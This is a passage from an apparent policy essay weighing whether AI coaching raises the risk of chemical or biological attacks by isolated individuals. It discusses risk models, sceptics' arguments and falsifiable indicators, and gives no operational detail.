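However, this reasoning is about groups, while the novice argument is mostly about individuals, and a person who wants society to collapse has no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian concede that the bigger danger comes from cults and nihilistic individuals, and that small probabilities of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance". Righetti's model assumes that intent is extremely rare and still produces a sevenfold increase in risk, because the rare person with intent becomes more likely to have the ability.

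More people may also intend an attack if AI makes one seem more achievable. Righetti accounts for this by assuming that the share of capable science graduates who would attempt an attack doubles once AI can coach them. The doubling is a guess, but it seems right to assume an increase.

The sceptics' position would look much weaker if police began to find serious chemical or biological projects run by isolated people with no organisation, little money and no relevant training, particularly if those projects had got further than Aum's biological one. A single case could be a fluke, but several within a few years would be hard to reconcile with the idea that organisation is the main limit. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, similarly makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical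 attack with AI's help may happen. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote it.
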